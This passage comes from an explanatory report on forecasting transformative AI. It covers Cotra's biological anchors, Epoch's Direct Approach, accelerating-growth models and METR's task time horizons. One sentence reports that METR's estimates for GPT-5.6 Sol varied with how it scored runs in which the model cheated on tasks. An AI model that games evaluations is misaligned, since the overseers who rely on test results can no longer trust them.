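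A chain of conditions can also underestimate the probability of transformative AI by omitting alternative routes. Robots are necessary under this definition, but AI that did only cognitive work could still transform the economy. The calculation can just as easily overestimate the probability, because it treats any necessary condition missing from the list as certain to be met. The chain is most useful for locating disagreements, and the cost of running AGI is clearly one of the largest.

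### A rate that rises with each advance

All the models in this section so far assume that one breakthrough doesn't make the next arrive sooner. That assumption fails if AI speeds up AI research. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study the simplest random process with such feedback, a pure birth process, in which a count only goes up.

Let A be the level of AI software. The next advance arrives at the rate

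κ × A^ε,

where κ is a constant, and multiplies A by 1 + h. The exponent ε is the difference between two effects: how strongly additional research labour speeds up progress, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If ε is positive, each advance multiplies the rate by

ρ = (1 + h)^ε.

Starting from a rate q, the average waits are 1/q, 1/(qρ), 1/(qρ²) and so on. They shrink fast enough that infinitely many advances fit into a finite time, which averages

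1/(q × (1 − 1/ρ)).

The authors call that moment the explosion. It never happens if ε is zero or negative. The infinity comes from an idealised formula, and any physical limit on the rate would prevent it. So would a fixed delay between making an advance and using it in research, however short, although growth could still be extremely fast.

For illustration, Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months from a working paper by Chan and colleagues (2026). Chan and colleagues' equation has no randomness, so it gives a single date for the explosion. In the random version, the uncertainty about the date depends on the size of each advance.

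| Effect of one advance on A | Average time to explosion | Range with 5% of the probability on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

As in the Erlang model, many small steps make the date more predictable than a few large ones.

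Advances can differ in size. Suppose the probability that h exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−bε), where b is a positive number. This is a Lomax distribution, which also described the remaining wait in the Poisson model with an unknown rate. The time to the explosion, measured in units of the current average wait for an advance, then follows a gamma distribution with shape b + 1. When b = 4, this is exactly the distribution of the wait for five breakthroughs at a constant rate, so the date alone couldn't show which of the two processes had produced the explosion.

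The two processes differ in how the forecast changes as breakthroughs occur. In the Erlang model, the standard deviation of the remaining wait is 45% of its mean with five breakthroughs to go and 100% with one to go. In the pure birth model with equal advances, this percentage never changes, because each advance multiplies every future rate by the same ρ, so the distribution of the time left shrinks without changing shape. If each advance doubles A, the standard deviation is always 37% of the mean, and the middle 90% of the distribution always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current average wait for the next advance. That range is about 22 months wide when the average wait is 4.5 months, and five months wide when it is one month.

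To have a 95% probability of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months to prepare therefore has to begin while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months, and waiting for a more precise forecast would not help.

That result assumes that ε and the other parameters are known. If ε might be close to zero, the distribution gains a power-law tail with exponent 1, and the average wait becomes infinite even if an explosion is certain. In an example from Li and colleagues that uses a wide prior and the equation without randomness, ε has a 74% chance of being positive. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years. Observing the process could reduce this uncertainty.

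### How many advances it takes to notice

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell an accelerating process from a steady one. The observer sees the first n waiting times and then decides once. The observer already knows the starting rate and the factor ρ by which each advance would raise it if there were acceleration. To keep the chance of error at 5% under either hypothesis, the number of advances needed is approximately

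n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

where ℓ is the natural logarithm of ρ, and z is 1.645, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The first factor comes to 3.19.

The formula gives an n of about 15 if each advance raises the rate by 10% (ℓ = 0.0953), and about 69 if each raises it by 1% (ℓ = 0.00995). In the cases that Li and colleagues solved exactly, the true number was one or two higher than the formula gives.

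A tenfold smaller effect requires only about 4.6 times as many observations, because each observation carries more evidence than the last. After k advances, the logarithm of the rate differs between the hypotheses by kℓ, and the next waiting time carries information in proportion to (kℓ)². The total over n advances is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³. This total has to reach a fixed level, so the required n grows in proportion to ℓ^(−2/3) as ℓ shrinks.

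If each advance raises the rate by 10%, detection comes after 15 advances, when the rate is 4.2 times as high and only 24% of the original expected time to the explosion remains. If each advance raises it by 1%, detection comes after 69 advances, when the rate has doubled and half the expected time remains. Acceleration made up of many small advances is thus easier to catch early.

Nobody monitoring real AI research would have such favourable conditions. Li and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that an observer who does not know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many advances, or roughly 24 and 110 in the two examples. If ρ could be arbitrarily close to 1, no fixed number of observations is enough.

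Deciding what counts as an advance is harder still. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and soon withdrew three of them because of a sign error. An observer could count the release as hundreds of advances or as one. Li and colleagues' model also leaves out computing power and data, and the size of an advance in it does not correspond directly to anything measurable. They state that their numbers are illustrations and that they offer no forecast of AI development.

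### Random growth in world output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman applied a related idea to the world economy. Output in his model tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks push it up or down, so the model allows for setbacks, unlike a pure birth process. He fitted it to estimates of world output over thousands of years. Simulated output can become infinite in finite time, as in the equations for AI research, but the shocks make the date vary between simulations, which produces a distribution of dates.

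Roodman's model doesn't include AI, so, as with Hanson's model, a forecaster would have to judge separately whether AI caused the explosive growth. Epoch AI left Roodman's work out of its timeline comparison because the work contains no explicit forecast of when AI will arrive.

Extrapolating accelerating growth has gone wrong before. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve without randomness to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, as people had fewer children. Adding random shocks would have produced a range of dates instead of a single one, but the range would still have assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

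## A probability distribution over the computing power required

Nobody has a list of the breakthroughs that TAI needs, but developers can measure the computing power they use. If enough computing power would produce TAI, a forecaster can estimate how much is needed and when someone will be able to afford it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built the best-known model of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy. She first estimated how much training compute TAI would take with 2020 algorithms, assuming that researchers had two to five years to design the system. No existing system shows how much is needed, so she based her estimates on comparisons with biology.

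### Six biological anchors

Three of the six comparisons, or anchors, start from the human brain at work. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and assumes that a transformative system would need ten times as much. Going by the proportions of existing neural networks, such a system would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The compute needed to train it is then

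training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ,

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, P is the number of parameters and KPᵅ is the number of training examples. Cotra puts α at about 0.8, so the number of examples grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters.

H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while a system learning to run a company might wait months. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible, so she splits the range into short, medium and long horizons. Her median for the medium horizon corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples of nine hours each.

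The genome anchor also uses a long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, about 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by the billion seconds from birth to age 32, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises this about a thousandfold, partly because machines learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. The evolution anchor estimates the computation done by all the animals that have lived since the first neurons. Cotra assumes an average population of 10²¹ creatures over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a small worm's nervous system, which performs 10⁴ FLOP a second. This gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

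| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

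Each hypothesis has its own wide distribution, and Cotra averages them using these weights. The result gives noticeable probability to anything between 10²⁴ and 10⁵⁰ FLOP, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Ordered from least to most computing power, the first three hypotheses have 35% of the weight and the first four have 65%, so the median falls in the middle of the fourth, the medium-horizon hypothesis, at roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The more exotic hypotheses mainly affect the width of the distribution.

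Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra lowered the probability they gave to small amounts of compute. The game-playing system AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million, and she reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built TAI or at least made a lot of money trying. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP by progressively smaller amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, which is one reason she gave that anchor a low weight.

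### From a requirement to a date

The compute available for a training run is the money someone will spend on it multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Adjusting this for better algorithms gives the effective compute. The probability that TAI is possible by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below that year's effective compute.

A rough reconstruction shows how the inputs produce a date. Cotra's original spreadsheet has a $1 billion training run in 2025, when a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, which adds 0.12 OOMs a year, and that spending would double every two years, which adds 0.15. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Using three years for simplicity adds another 0.10. Effective compute,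 measured in 2020 algorithms, therefore rises from about 10²⁷·¹ FLOP in 2025 to 10³²·⁷ in 2040. If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, effective compute grows by 0.23 OOMs a year and passes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2048. Cotra's full calculation gives a median of about 2052.

That calculation puts the chance of TAI at 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The implied hazard falls from about 3.3% a year between 2036 and 2052 to less than 2% a year in the second half of the century, because spending can no longer grow faster than the economy. Cotra assumes that TAI will not arrive this century in the 10% of cases where even the evolution anchor is too low.

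### A version with a normal distribution

A simpler model makes it easier to see what each input does. Suppose the logarithm (to base 10) of the requirement is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Effective compute starts at 10 to the power c₀ and grows by g OOMs a year. The requirement is below the compute available after t years with probability

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((c₀ + gt − μ)/σ),

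where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The median wait is the time at which the bracket equals zero, which is (μ − c₀)/g years. The standard deviation of the wait is σ/g years, so faster growth makes the date both earlier and more certain.

Writing z for the value in the bracket and φ for the standard normal density, the hazard is

h(t) = (g/σ) × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

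Faster growth in computing power (a higher g) raises the hazard at once, as in the trial models, and also raises it in later years by making z rise faster.

The next table uses illustrative inputs, with σ = 4 and a start at the end of 2026. It sets c₀ at 29, which roughly corresponds to the largest known training run multiplied by 200 to account for better algorithms since 2020. With μ = 35, the formula gives a 6.7% chance that the available compute is already enough. Since TAI has not arrived, the ten-year column removes the part of the distribution below c₀ and rescales the rest, much as Cotra did with her low values.

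| μ | g (OOMs a year) | Median wait from the formula | Chance within 10 years, given no TAI yet | Hazard now | Hazard after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.25 | 24 years | 13% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 35 | 0.5 | 12 years | 36% | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| 35 | 1 | 6 years | 83% | 3.5% | 38% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 6 years | 60% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 38 | 0.5 | 18 years | 15% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

Halving the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the chance of TAI within ten years slightly more than does a thousandfold increase in the computing power needed to train it. The same rescaling lengthens the median wait by about eight months with μ = 35 and g = 0.5, and by more than two years with μ = 32.

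In all five rows the hazard rises for as long as compute keeps growing, because the normal distribution's thin upper tail implies that some foreseeable amount of compute is almost certainly enough. If a forecaster instead reserves a 10% chance for "never", as Cotra does for this century, the hazard eventually falls. With μ = 35 and g = 0.5, it peaks in year 19 at about 11% a year and drops to 5% by year 28, because each year without TAI makes it more likely that compute alone won't produce it.

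### The same model with other people's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. Several questions matched inputs to Cotra's model closely enough for Hadshar to rerun it with the superforecasters' median answers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution over the computing power required.

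| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending on that run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough compute by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
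| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The first row uses Cotra's revised figure from 2022, when she raised her estimate nearly tenfold to allow for a better chip, large companies' discounts and more efficient use of the hardware. The XPT question was about retail prices, which explains much of that gap. For spending growth, which matters most, Cotra worked backwards from what companies and governments might pay for a transformative system, while many superforecasters started from current costs and added a modest multiple.

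The superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress, but this did little to offset the slow growth in spending they also predicted. One likely reason is that Cotra's model limits how far algorithms can improve. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, for example, the computing power required can fall by only about two orders of magnitude in total.

With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model's probability of enough compute for TAI by 2070 was about 35%, whereas their median forecast for TAI itself by that year was 3.75%. The questions differ, since the superforecasters had to predict a year in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, which might not happen even if there were enough compute. But the ninefold gap also suggests that many of them rejected Cotra's compute requirements, or the idea that enough compute would bring TAI. Their answers were also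 not fully consistent, since they gave the same kind of growth a lower probability by 2100 (3%) than by 2070.

Cotra, by contrast, shortened her timelines. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included the less demanding definition of TAI, surprisingly fast progress and a greater chance that short-horizon training would be enough. The forecast implies an average hazard of about 2% a year until 2030, 4.5% from 2030 to 2036 and 3.5% from 2036 to 2050.

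### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives the requirement from the performance of language models instead of from biology. It starts from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts how well a model will do. In the version that Epoch AI uses, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words) has a loss of

L = E + AN⁻ᵅ + BD⁻ᵝ,

where the loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part that no model could remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The excess, L − E, is how far the model's text differs statistically from human text.

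The smaller this excess, the more text a judge has to read to tell the two apart. For an ideal judge, each token of the model's output adds L − E units of evidence on average, so reaching odds of ten to one takes about k = ln 10 / (L − E) tokens, where ln 10 is about 2.3. Epoch reasons that if even an expert can't distinguish a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model could probably do science, which would be transformative.

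Epoch assumes that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, and that a transformative model would have to withstand between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens of human scrutiny. At the geometric mean of that range, about 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge would need about 400, so the excess loss must be no more than 2.3/400, or 0.006. With Epoch's central values for the scaling law, the model that achieves this with the least compute has about 10¹⁵ parameters, trains on 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens and needs about 10³⁴ FLOP. That is close to Cotra's median, although the two methods share almost no inputs.

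The agreement is weak evidence because the compute estimate is extremely sensitive to assumptions about the judge. With the compute-optimal balance of parameters and data, excess loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.15. Making a model last ten times as many tokens before the judge detects it therefore takes 6.5 OOMs more compute. Epoch's range for the number of tokens, which comes from a poll of its own staff, alone spreads the compute estimate over about 13 OOMs. The factor of 53 for human slowness, which Epoch calls perhaps the most subjective input, adds several more.

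Epoch treats the result as an upper bound because automating research may take less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. It therefore cuts the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths, which lowers a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP to about 10³¹·⁴. It also lowers the probability of small requirements because models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP were not transformative.

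An interactive version of the model, released in 2023, combined this distribution with uncertain forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. Its default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. The average hazard is about 12% a year from 2023 to 2030, 5% over the next twenty years and 1% after 2050. The hazard falls because spending eventually reaches its maximum share of world output and algorithmic progress approaches a ceiling.

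The early median depends partly on an aggressive spending forecast. Epoch first assumed spending growth of 34% to 91% a year and later raised this to 146% to 246%, although the historical range it cites is 26% to 151%. The technical appendix still has the older figures. Epoch also warned that the model's output was not its authors' overall view.

### How the trends have turned out

Six years of data now allow a partial check of Cotra's inputs. Her forecast for hardware prices has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimated that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, the level she had projected for 2025 in her original spreadsheet. By another Epoch estimate, which Hadshar cites, computation per dollar in 2023 already exceeded the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. The two estimates differ because a chip's advertised speed is much higher than the speed it sustains in training.

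Cotra's assumption that prices will keep halving every 2.5 years until the 2040s is much less certain. She chose a rate between the halving times of one to two years under Moore's law and the three to four years seen from 2008 to 2018. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gives an 80% chance that this rate is too optimistic. One reader of that critique added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates, a factory that cost $17 billion in 2020 would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another reader replied that each new factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip steady. That answers the objection for now, but it doesn't explain who could pay for the later factories.

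Cotra overestimated spending on training runs, and the superforecasters underestimated it. Cotra expected a $1 billion run in 2025, but none had publicly appeared by July 2026. The superforecasters predicted $35 million for 2024, but spending had already passed that by 2023. Cotra's error may be smaller than it seems, because she expected the most expensive runs to go unreleased.

The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. She assumed slower progress than the study had found because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that no system has yet performed.

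| Estimate | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast for a transformative system | 1.2 to 1.4-fold |
| Superforecasters, image recognition, 2024–2030 | 1.5-fold |
| OpenAI, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | 2.5-fold |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI figure used in a 2025 review by John Crox | 3.0-fold |

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the model's error to this input. It reports Crox's finding that effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected. The larger figure combines threefold gains in algorithms with 3.6-fold growth in training compute. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that training compute was growing fivefold a year.

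In the earlier reconstruction, the date depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that this figure grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020 and continue to, effective compute passes Cotra's median requirement in late 2031, when the run costs tens of billions of dollars. If the requirement instead halves only every three years, the same growth in compute would have to last until 2037, when a single run would cost more than $10 trillion. Capping the cost at about $300 billion, and letting it grow 3% a year after that, delays the date to about 2045. In the first case, raising the annual growth in compute from 3.6-fold to fivefold brings the date forward by only about half a year.

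The evidence favours the faster rate for language models, but it doesn't settle how fast the requirement for TAI is falling. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Astral Codex Ten argues that frontier AI is a hard task with plenty of room for improvement, so the faster figures apply. Cotra's reason for expecting slower progress still has some merit, because nobody has measured efficiency on a transformative task. However, threefold gains a year for six years amount to 2.9 OOMs, already more than the two OOMs she allowed for the short-horizon anchor over the rest of the century.

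### Are brains the right yardstick?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that the whole method was flawed. He didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI whose computing needs had nothing to do with the brain's. Knowing how much computation birds' brains perform wouldn't have helped anyone predict when aeroplanes would arrive. I. J. Good's forecast of 1993 went wrong in a similar way.

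Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but replied that the anchors only have to limit the answer, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The evolution anchor is the clearest example. AlphaStar's training used less computation than Cotra attributes to one second of evolution, yet it produced a system far more capable than a primitive worm. She therefore thought it about 90% likely that evolution's total or less would be enough. But an upper bound on the requirement limits the date only if computing power keeps growing, and under her conservative assumptions developers don't come close to the evolution anchor this century.

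Yudkowsky's objection also favoured an earlier date, because a new approach would add a second route to TAI. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such approach had appeared by 2026 and that progress had come mostly from larger training runs and better algorithms, as Cotra expected. It also finds that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes her result. The stranger anchors therefore matter less, but the forecast still depends on the comparison with the human brain, which nobody can test until TAI exists.

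### Is there a single requirement?

The threshold formula assumes that whether a system is transformative depends only on training compute. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by running models for longer on each question. A system could therefore become transformative with less training if its operator spent more on running it. A related problem appears in the earlier comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4, where the model trained with less compute scored higher.

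Effective compute can account for some of this by counting such methods as algorithmic gains. Astral Codex Ten argues that the change is too small to matter when the scale spans a dozen orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for Cotra's original forecast, but less so now that the remaining gap may be only about five orders of magnitude, because a shift of one or two then moves the date by years.

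The horizon length, H in Cotra's formula, is hard to check by looking at the tasks a model can complete. It measures how much experience each training example requires, and a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can still complete a long task. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless rules out the short-horizon anchor because current systems can already do tasks lasting hours without being transformative. Cotra found short-horizon training more plausible after seeing the progress made by 2022.

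### Uncertain growth

The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist called Cotra's model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues, since enough years of growth make even the evolution anchor affordable. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model is still useful for turning them into a date. It concedes his broader point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

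Cotra put a careful distribution on the computing power required but used single values for prices, spending and algorithms. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that this leaves much of the uncertainty out of the final forecast. A reader replied that including it would also raise the chance of an early date. The illustrative model shows that both are right. With μ = 35 and growth known to be 0.5 OOMs a year, the chance of TAI within five years is 13%, and the chance that it takes more than thirty years is about 1%. If growth is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1 OOM a year, those chances rise to 21% and 19%.

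## A trendline extended to a threshold: the length of tasks AI can do

Cotra's and Epoch AI's models forecast computing power and estimate how much of it TAI needs. A trendline model instead extrapolates a measure of what AI systems can already do. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people.

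### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, for example, while making a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate.

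An AI system then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The number h is the system's 50% time horizon, because at t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the system can work alone. The system usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task must also be a single coherent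 piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the horizons of all systems together.

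METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196.5 days, close to the earlier result, but it was 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

### Extending the line

If the horizon is H today, doubles every D days and has to reach a threshold θ, the forecast is

date = today + D × log₂(θ/H).

METR's most recent chart entry, from May 2026, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, 167 hours, as their threshold. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, and the team could not rule out that an AI with this horizon would transform society. A working month is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings from it. The table counts from March 2026, when METR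 evaluated the system.

| Doubling time | Systems in the fit | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 0.8 years (January 2027) | 1.7 years (November 2027) |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 1.2 years (mid-2027) | 2.5 years (September 2028) |
| 207 days | 2019–2025 | 1.9 years (February 2028) | 3.9 years (February 2030) |

Since 16 hours is a lower bound, the true dates would be earlier if the slopes are right. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, adds that the early version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April.

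All three dates for a working month fall before mid-2028, the start of the 80% interval that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. Even the slowest trend now gives an earlier date because the horizon is above the old trendline, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The interval allowed for noise in the data but not for a change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from such changes and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

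### Slope, starting value or threshold

An error in the doubling time recurs in every doubling, so it grows with the distance to the threshold, unlike an error in the starting value. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and was about eight doublings short of a working month. If the true doubling time were twice their estimate, the forecast date would be 4.8 years later. If o1's true horizon were half their estimate, the date would be only 0.6 years later.

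Uncertainty in the starting value is harder to dismiss for the newest systems. In June 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. At 270 hours, the horizon would already exceed a working month.

The threshold is the least certain input when forecasting something more than a test result. One proposed threshold for the AI Futures Project's automated coder is 125 years of human work, or about 250,000 working hours. The central case in the next table has a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon of 16 hours and a threshold of 2,000 hours, which gives a wait of 2.5 years. Each row changes one input.

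| Input | Range | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, wrong by a factor of two | 32 to 8 hours | 2.1 to 2.9 years |
| Starting horizon, with the range for GPT-5.6 Sol | 270 to 11 hours | 1.0 to 2.7 years |
| Doubling time | 89 to 207 days | 1.7 to 3.9 years |
| Threshold | 167 to 250,000 hours | 1.2 to 5.0 years |

For a threshold of one working year, the slope affects the forecast date most, but the choice of threshold can matter more. The range of thresholds is wide because nobody knows what length of software task corresponds to TAI, or even to a company that no longer needs programmers. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, and that AI systems performed about as the contractors' times would predict. If the threshold is a maintainer's working month, it is therefore 5 to 18 times longer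 in METR's hours, which delays the date by 0.8 to 1.5 years in the central case.

Sampling error explains little of the spread in doubling times. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes doubling times of both 89 and 207 days. The choice of years to include matters more, and so does the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, compared with 131 for the newer set. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to thresholds from a working day to a working year and obtains its ranges by repeatedly resampling the AI systems in the fit. The paper acknowledges that these ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

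### A line has no hazard rate

Like any threshold model, a trendline with known inputs gives a single date. The survival function stays at 1 until that date and then drops to 0, so there is no meaningful annual hazard before it. The model gives a probability distribution only when the forecaster is unsure of D, H or θ.

Suppose the forecaster's distribution for the doubling time is lognormal, with a median of 131 days and an 80% chance that it lies between 86 and 200 days. The chance that the horizon reaches 2,000 hours is then 25% within two years of March 2026, 71% within three and 98% within five. If the horizon has not reached 2,000 hours after two years, the chance that it does so in the third is 61%. None of the trial models gives a hazard close to that high.

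The forecast gives only a 2% chance of a wait longer than five years because it assumes that exponential growth will continue. A forecaster who gives a 20% probability to growth stalling before the threshold would lower the five-year figure from 98% to 79%. That 20% would have to come from judgement, because the data so far provide very little evidence about whether or when growth will level off. As Kwa and colleagues note, the early part of a curve that later levels off looks almost the same as an exponential.

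### When each doubling takes less time

The doubling time may itself be shrinking. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, n doublings take

D + Dr + Dr² + … + Drⁿ⁻¹ = D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If r is less than 1, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time of D/(1 − r), much as the level of AI software does in Li and colleagues' pure birth process. With D = 131 days and r = 0.9, that takes 1,310 days, or 3.6 years. The table applies the formula to a starting horizon of 16 hours.

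| r | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 250,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | Never |
| 0.95 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.8 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

Acceleration hardly changes the date when the horizon reaches a working month, but it greatly changes the dates for distant thresholds. It also makes the choice of threshold less important, since with r = 0.8 the horizon goes from 2,000 hours to 250,000 in about four months.

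Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI has an infinite 50% horizon if it can complete every task that human experts can, however long, with a success rate of at least 50%. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. This argument is sound, but it doesn't determine when the acceleration starts or the value of r.

The measurements also don't settle whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to 2025 very well and that a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time, fitted poorly. But on a simple hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the last (r = 0.5). Rejecting that curve doesn't rule out a smaller reduction, such as r = 0.95.

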